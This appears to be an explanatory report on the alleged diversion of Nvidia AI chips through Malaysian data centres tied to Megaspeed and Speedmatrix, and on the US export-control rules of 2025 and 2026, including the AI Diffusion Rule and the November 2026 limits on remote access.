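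Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing and says it complies with US and local law. It says that Alice Huang left in August 2025 and that no verifiable evidence supports the press reports about its business. It has hired outside lawyers for an internal investigation.

Chinese companies have rented Nvidia computing power in Malaysian data centers, which gives them access to advanced chips without importing them into China. The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that four Chinese engineers had flown from Beijing to Kuala Lumpur that March with hard drives containing data for training an AI model. Their employer had rented about 300 servers containing Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data center. US export controls do not generally prohibit this kind of rental, but the Commerce Department warned in May 2025 that providing computing power to train AI models may require a license if the provider knows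 the models will be used for weapons of mass destruction or military-intelligence purposes.

### Malaysia's two statements

On 10 November 2026 Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Ghani, said that Speedmatrix was not under investigation because there was no "credible evidence or a formal request from any foreign authority". Three days later his ministry said it had never cleared Speedmatrix or Megaspeed. It said that officials' visits to data centres where Speedmatrix was a tenant were routine monitoring and should not be taken as clearance.

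MITI also said on 13 November that it was working with customs to find out whether any chips Speedmatrix imported had since left Malaysia. The ministry was responding to allegations that the firm may have helped deliver restricted chips to China, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia probes possible chip re-exports by S'pore-based Megaspeed's subsidiary SpeedMatrix* (2026), a Reuters story. The same day, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said there had been no indication that Megaspeed had moved Nvidia chips out of Malaysia, and that neither Singapore nor the United States had made a formal request about it.

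Anwar's remark is weak evidence that the chips stayed, because his government was still checking when he made it. Chips that left before July 2025 will be the hardest to check, because exporters did not need a permit then. Shipping them could have broken US law but not Malaysian law, unless someone lied to customs about the contents. Visiting the data centres would help only if officials knew how many servers Speedmatrix had imported and could match their serial numbers.

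### The Entity List

On 23 November BIS filed a rule adding Megaspeed, Speedmatrix and five other companies to the Entity List. BIS cited a "significant risk" that they were, or would become, involved in diverting advanced computing goods to unauthorised users. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out that BIS did not say any diversion had happened. No charges against Megaspeed have appeared in public reports.

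BIS can list a company on much less evidence than a criminal conviction requires. A committee of officials from several departments needs reasonable cause, based on specific facts, to believe the company is involved in activity contrary to US interests or poses a significant risk of it. The committee does not have to hear from the company first. The listing therefore shows that officials took the suspicion seriously, but it adds no public evidence that chips left Malaysia.

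BIS placed three companies under Malaysia on its Entity List: Speedmatrix, MSFusion and PT Megaspeed International. MITI counted only the first two as Malaysian, according to The Star's *Two Malaysian entities added to US BIS entity list* (2026). "PT" is the usual prefix for an Indonesian limited company, so the third may be an Indonesian company with an address in Malaysia.

Another of the seven, Apex Enterprise Solutions in Singapore, is an Alibaba subsidiary, according to Reuters. Alibaba said that Apex had never diverted restricted chips and that it would pursue all legal avenues to protect its rights.

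The listed companies now need a licence for anything subject to US export law, and BIS will normally refuse it. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, doubted that this would block chip sales, because BIS had left out a footnote that often extends such listings to foreign-made goods. According to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026), an article on ChinaTechNews.com, BIS rejected that reading, and officials argued that existing rules already cover advanced chips wherever they are made. BIS seems to have the stronger argument on Nvidia's chips, since the foreign direct product rule for advanced computing applies worldwide.

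### What happens to the servers

The listing restricts what Speedmatrix can receive but does not take away the servers it already has, so the more immediate pressure comes from landlords and banks. Malaysia advised data centres not to host, lease space to or serve any of the seven companies, according to CNA's *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms* (2026).

DayOne began contacting its lenders on 24 November and told them it would end its contracts with Speedmatrix within 90 days. It had reason to hurry because it hopes to list its shares in the United States, according to Malaysiakini's *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy* (2026). YTL Power, the parent of YTL's data-centre business, had lost an eighth of its market value, or RM5.5 billion, in the week of 10 November as investors worried about its exposure to Megaspeed.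 Bankers told Teoh that about half of all financing deals for planned Malaysian data centres had stalled. One said no lender would deal with a company once the United States began investigating it.

Ending the lease may cut off some Chinese customers, but if Speedmatrix filled its 18 megawatts, it also has to move or sell up to 12,000 chips. A quick sale to an obscure local buyer would need no Malaysian permit and would make the chips harder to trace than they were in DayOne's building, where the tenant was known.

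### The Blackwell chips in Shanghai

The most concrete evidence of restricted hardware near Megaspeed's circle comes from a Shanghai data centre with ties to Alice Huang. Bloomberg reported on 27 November that two Chinese companies had installed Blackwell chips there. Its reporters found the hardware listed in loan documents. One company, Shanghai Shuoyao, had pledged a GB300 NVL72 as collateral for a 96 million yuan ($14 million) loan. The Business Times' *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026), which carried Bloomberg's story, describes the GB300 NVL72 as a rack about two metres tall that holds 72 Blackwell Ultra chips and can weigh more than 1,500 kilograms.

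The second company, Shanghai Kezhan, listed a GB200 server, which also uses Blackwell chips, and 32 servers with H200s. If each H200 server held eight chips, there were 256 H200s. The company took out its loan in late 2025, before BIS relaxed its policy on H200 sales to China, so probably no one had a licence to send them.

The documents are good evidence that restricted chips reached Shanghai, since a borrower has little reason to invent a serial number that its lender can check. They don't show that the chips came through Malaysia. *Nvidia Blackwell chips pledged for $14M loan at Huang-linked site* (Stan, 2026) reports that Bloomberg matched the rack's serial number to the Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte, which would not say who first bought the rack, and that the route to China remains "unclear". Shuoyao describes its ties to Megaspeed as ordinary commercial cooperation. Kezhan's parent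 company is in Tokyo, so Japan is at least as plausible a route for its servers as Malaysia.

The dates also make a simple explanation involving Speedmatrix less likely. The first GB300 racks reached customers in July 2025, after Nvidia had put Megaspeed on its no-sell list, so if Megaspeed supplied the rack in Shanghai, it probably bought it through an intermediary. If the rack passed through Malaysia after 14 July 2025, it needed an export permit, so either MITI has a record of it or someone broke Malaysian law.

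Faisal reports that Gigabyte traced servers in Shanghai to a Malaysian customer, which would be the missing link if it concerns the same hardware. The report does not fit well with Gigabyte's refusal to name the buyer to Bloomberg, though the company may have said more later, or the two accounts may describe different machines. Gigabyte's sales records would show who first bought the rack, and US investigators could get them much more easily than reporters could.

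## US licensing rules for AI chips sent to Malaysia, 2025 to 2026

In 2025 and 2026, the United States wrote two sets of licensing rules for AI chips sent to Malaysia, but enforced only the second. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have capped the number of chips the country could receive. The November 2026 rule has no cap but requires a licence for almost every non-American buyer and limits how much computing power a data centre can rent to Chinese companies.

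### The AI Diffusion Rule

BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule on 15 January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration. It sorted countries into three tiers. The United States and 18 close partners, including Japan, Britain and Taiwan, could buy AI chips almost freely. China and other countries under a US arms embargo remained barred from buying them. Malaysia was in the middle tier with most other countries, including Singapore, India and Switzerland.

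The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, capped AI chip exports to each middle-tier country at 790 million in total processing performance (TPP) for 2025 to 2027 combined. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the cap came to about 50,000 H100s. BIS would normally approve licences until a country reached its cap and refuse them after that.

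At 1.5 kilowatts each, 50,000 H100s need 75 megawatts, about a twentieth of Malaysia's current data-centre capacity. The 36,000 B200 chips that ByteDance reportedly planned to use through Aolani Cloud would total about 1.3 billion TPP, well over Malaysia's entire three-year allowance.

Small orders did not count towards the cap. A buyer could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. This would have suited a university or a company with a modest cluster, but a smuggler using ten apparently unrelated shell companies could have ordered 17,000 H100s a year.

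Large projects could avoid the cap if the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) approved the data-centre operator. This route built on a programme in BIS's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024). A company from a top-tier country could apply once to build in many countries, as long as it kept at least three-quarters of its AI computing power in top-tier countries and no more than 7% in any single middle-tier country. A US cloud company with a million H100s could therefore have put up to 70,000 of them in Malaysia.

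A Malaysian company such as YTL could have applied for approval to build only in Malaysia. If approved, it could have installed about 5.06 billion TPP there by the end of 2027, the equivalent of 320,000 H100s and more than six times the national cap. Approved operators had to meet security and reporting conditions, so the cap mainly limited companies the US had not vetted.

### Eighteen months without enforcement

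Exporters were due to start complying with most of the rule on 15 May 2025. On 13 May, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. It said the rule would have burdened US companies and harmed relations with dozens of countries by downgrading them to a second tier.

The rule stayed in the regulations until BIS formally rescinded it in November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster, this left companies unsure whether the parts that had only codified earlier BIS guidance were still valid. Most Malaysian buyers, though, could order any number of chips without a US licence.

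In early July 2025 Bloomberg reported that the Commerce Department had drafted a rule requiring licences for AI chips sent to Malaysia and Thailand. Its purpose was to stop China from getting chips through intermediaries in the two countries. The draft would have let companies from the United States and a few dozen friendly countries keep shipping chips to both without a licence for a few months. It also had exemptions to protect supply chains, because many chipmakers package their products in Southeast Asia.

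BIS did not issue the draft rule at the time. Malaysia introduced its own export permit later that month. The timing suggests that Malaysia hoped to prevent the US rule, though it had also been under US pressure since March.

Malaysia then made a broader promise in the trade agreement that Anwar and President Trump signed in Kuala Lumpur on 26 October 2025. It agreed to align with US unilateral export controls and to keep its companies from undermining them. If Malaysia fully kept this promise, shipping an H100 to China without a US licence could become an offence under Malaysian law, even if the exporter had a Malaysian permit.

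The agreement did not take effect on signing, because both governments first had to complete their domestic procedures. Its future has been in doubt since February 2026, when the US Supreme Court struck down the emergency tariffs that had given Malaysia much of its reason to sign. After the November 2026 rule came out, Malaysia's deputy trade minister, Sim Tze Tzin, said the country would review past chip shipments under domestic law (Alhadjri and Zain, 2026, *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*).

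### What the November 2026 rule requires

BIS released the new rule on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. Its first main part requires a licence to export, re-export or transfer AI chips to or within Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil. BIS says these countries present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion", and the commerce secretary can add others.

Because the rule covers transfers within a country, it also applies to chips that arrived before November. If Speedmatrix sold its servers to another Malaysian company, for instance, the sale would now need a US licence.

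A buyer does not need this licence if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States. The exclusion depends on monthly reports, according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). Microsoft could therefore receive servers in Johor without a licence, while YTL could not.

The second part covers remote access to data centres anywhere in the world. A seller needs a licence if it knows its chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or any other country under a US arms embargo. BIS will review applications case by case. The exclusion for US companies covers only the five-country licence, so Microsoft would still need permission to rent a large cluster in Johor to a Chinese company.

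Formally, BIS still licenses the movement of the chips, not their rental, but it now asks who will use them afterwards. If a data centre starts serving Chinese customers above the limit after it receives the chips, the owner or operator has to get a licence. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a news summary, slightly oversimplifies the rule by describing it as treating remote access as an export.

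Commercial recommender systems, which choose products for online shoppers or videos for social media users, are exempt. That could help ByteDance, which needs many chips to choose what TikTok users see. But the same chips can train a chatbot, so an operator relying on the exemption would have to know what its customer was running on them.

The rule also affects companies that design chips in Malaysia. BIS presumes that an advanced logic chip is a controlled data-centre product unless the factory that makes it can show otherwise. Designers in countries to which AI chip exports require a licence now have fewer ways to overcome that presumption.

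### One data centre with a Chinese tenant

A limit of 12 million in total processing performance (TPP) allows about 760 H100s, which have a TPP of about 15,800 each. These would fill 95 eight-chip servers and use a little over one megawatt. The same limit allows only about 330 B200s, which have a TPP of nearly 36,000 each.

Suppose a Malaysian company owns 2,000 H100s in a Johor data centre and rents 600 of them to a Chinese tenant. Those 600 chips total 9.5 million TPP, which is below the limit. Renting the tenant another 200 would raise the total to 12.6 million, and the operator would need a licence even though no chip would move. The other 1,200 chips do not count as long as they serve customers from elsewhere.

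The rule adds together "linked" data centres, meaning sites that share resources and work as a unified whole, so the operator could not avoid the limit by putting the extra 200 chips in a second building and networking the two. Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to check whether BIS might count them as one, and to consider separating the computing power that serves Chinese customers from the rest.

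Actual rentals have been much larger. If the 300 servers that the four engineers' employer rented in 2025 held H100s, they would total about 38 million TPP, more than three times the limit. Speedmatrix's 18 megawatts at DayOne could power chips totaling about 16 times the limit.

The rule makes it much harder for Chinese companies to train the largest models abroad, but leaves room for smaller training runs and a good deal of running finished models. Under the rule, a company could still use 759 H100s to train a model like DeepSeek's V3 in about five months. It could also rent a smaller cluster from each of several unrelated operators. Those separate clusters wouldn't work well for training one large model, because the chips have to exchange data constantly, but they could run a finished model for customers.

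### The 90-day period and past rentals

Data centres that were already above the limit have 90 days to get a licence, until 17 February 2027. They must have the licence by then, so an operator that applies in time could still miss the deadline if BIS is slow. Shipments already on their way when the rule took effect have a separate grace period of about 30 days, ending on 21 December.

An operator that continues without a licence will "face future export restrictions". BIS could presumably stop the operator from buying more chips, but the phrase does not establish that continuing an existing rental would itself be an offence.

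BIS calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls" and says exporters already needed a licence to send chips "for" companies with headquarters in China. A broad reading of that requirement could cover chips that a neocloud bought in 2024 to serve Alibaba, even if the neocloud had no Chinese owner. Under that reading, neoclouds and their suppliers could face penalties for deals they had thought were lawful.

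Such a broad reading is doubtful. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), notes that in 2014 BIS reaffirmed its 2009 opinion on cloud computing, and concludes that US controls did not bar these rentals before November 2026. The 90-day period also suggests that the restriction is new, since BIS would have little reason to let data centres continue for three months if they had already been breaking the law.

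Rentals covered by the warning in BIS's May 2025 guidance may have been unlawful anyway.

### Arguments over the rule

The case for the remote-access control is that banning chip shipments to China achieves much less if Chinese companies can rent the same chips in Johor. Representative Michael Lawler, who sponsored a bill to control remote access, told Congress that the cloud gave China "a real tool to sidestep" US restrictions, according to *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), an Associated Press story in Newsday. The House has passed his bill.

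The five-country licence addresses smuggling. In the Singapore case, the suppliers allegedly relied on a buyer's promise, and BIS had no chance to check it before the servers left. BIS can now ask who owns the buyer and whether its data centre has enough power for the chips. A smuggler can still lie on a licence application, but would be lying to the US government and leaving a record before the chips moved.

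Supporters can also point to the scale of the problem. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), by analysts at the research firm SemiAnalysis, says their data show that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. At 1.5 kilowatts each, 1.5 gigawatts would be a million H100s, which is within Epoch AI's range for smuggling by all routes. The figure does not show how many of the chips passed through Malaysia.

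*Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (Patel, Doug and colleagues, 2026), published by the same firm shortly before BIS released the rule, supported some restrictions but warned that "poorly shaped ones are damaging to US interests". The five-country licence does some damage because it also slows sales to Malaysian banks, universities and cloud companies that have no Chinese customers. BIS can reduce the damage by approving those sales quickly, but the rule does not guarantee that it will.

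The exclusion for US companies gives them an advantage over Malaysian competitors. A reasonable argument for treating them differently is that the United States can more easily audit and punish companies based on its own soil. But a US address is easy to get, and a front company could pose as the American parent of a Malaysian buyer. Prosecutors allege that smugglers in the Florida case used a Tampa company as a front. BIS will have to check who controls the parent as well as where it is based.

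Smugglers could also move to a country outside the five. Japan, for example, is a plausible route for some of the servers found in Shanghai. The commerce secretary can add countries, but usually only after officials notice the new route. Chinese companies that rent chips have less to gain from moving, because the remote-access limit applies everywhere.

Critics have also questioned how the government made the rule. BIS said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written it, and a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". Johnson (2026) notes in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that the government also skipped the usual public consultation before the rule took effect. There was a case for speed, because advance notice would have given buyers months to stockpile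 chips. Companies can comment until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster suggests that they focus on the 12 million TPP threshold and how BIS adds up linked sites. However, the 90-day deadline may well pass before BIS has considered their comments.

Malaysia's main objection is political. On 1 December Anwar told parliament that his government would enforce export laws but would not accept conditions that kept China or other countries from investing in Malaysia. The rule does not forbid Chinese investment. A Chinese company can still build a data centre in Johor, but it needs a US licence to equip it with Nvidia chips, as it did before November.

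Anwar has more reason to worry about the penalties. The Commerce Department says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions or tighter chip controls. Malaysia has a lot to lose because its semiconductor trade with the United States is worth RM233 billion, according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026).

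### Early effects in Malaysia

Some of the damage to Malaysia's data-centre business came before the rule. On 13 November bankers told Teoh that they expected the stalled financing deals to be delayed by up to six months, until the US government clarified its plans. They were reacting to the Megaspeed affair and the prospect of new controls. One banker said operators still reported more demand than they could supply, but without GPUs "you can't even offer any compute".

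Nvidia then told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to a Financial Times report cited in The Straits Times' *Nvidia halts server shipments to four South-east Asian countries, including Singapore* (2026). Dell and Super Micro passed this on to buyers. It is unclear whether the halt is temporary or whether it covers US companies, which do not need the new licence. If it does cover them, Nvidia is being stricter than the rule requires.

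SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI. The total is not specific to Malaysia, and some of the delayed business may return once BIS starts granting licences.

The Malaysian government reacted more slowly than the companies. On 18 November, the trade minister, Johari Ghani, was still asking US officials how the licences would work and what the rule meant for data centres that serve third parties. He said Malaysia would notify all 117 approved data-centre projects once the US officially communicated the requirements, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026). The rule took effect the next day, so operators could not safely wait for that notice. Some of the projects are already running, and others are under construction and may not have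 their chips yet.

On 1 December Johari told parliament that Malaysia had asked the United States for the names of companies importing advanced Nvidia chips (CNA, *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips*, 2026). He asked how Washington expected Malaysia to enforce the rules "if we don't even know who are importing these chips".

The request is reasonable, but Malaysia could do more of this itself. It could require a licence to import AI chips, or make data centres report the chips they have installed. A US list would be most useful for chips that arrived before November, because the sellers' records should show the intended recipients. For newer shipments, BIS will have licence applications and the monthly reports on sales to US companies.

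A list of importers would also include any false names that smugglers had given, which could help Malaysian officials decide whom to investigate. They could start with a company that had supposedly received 500 servers but had no data centre.
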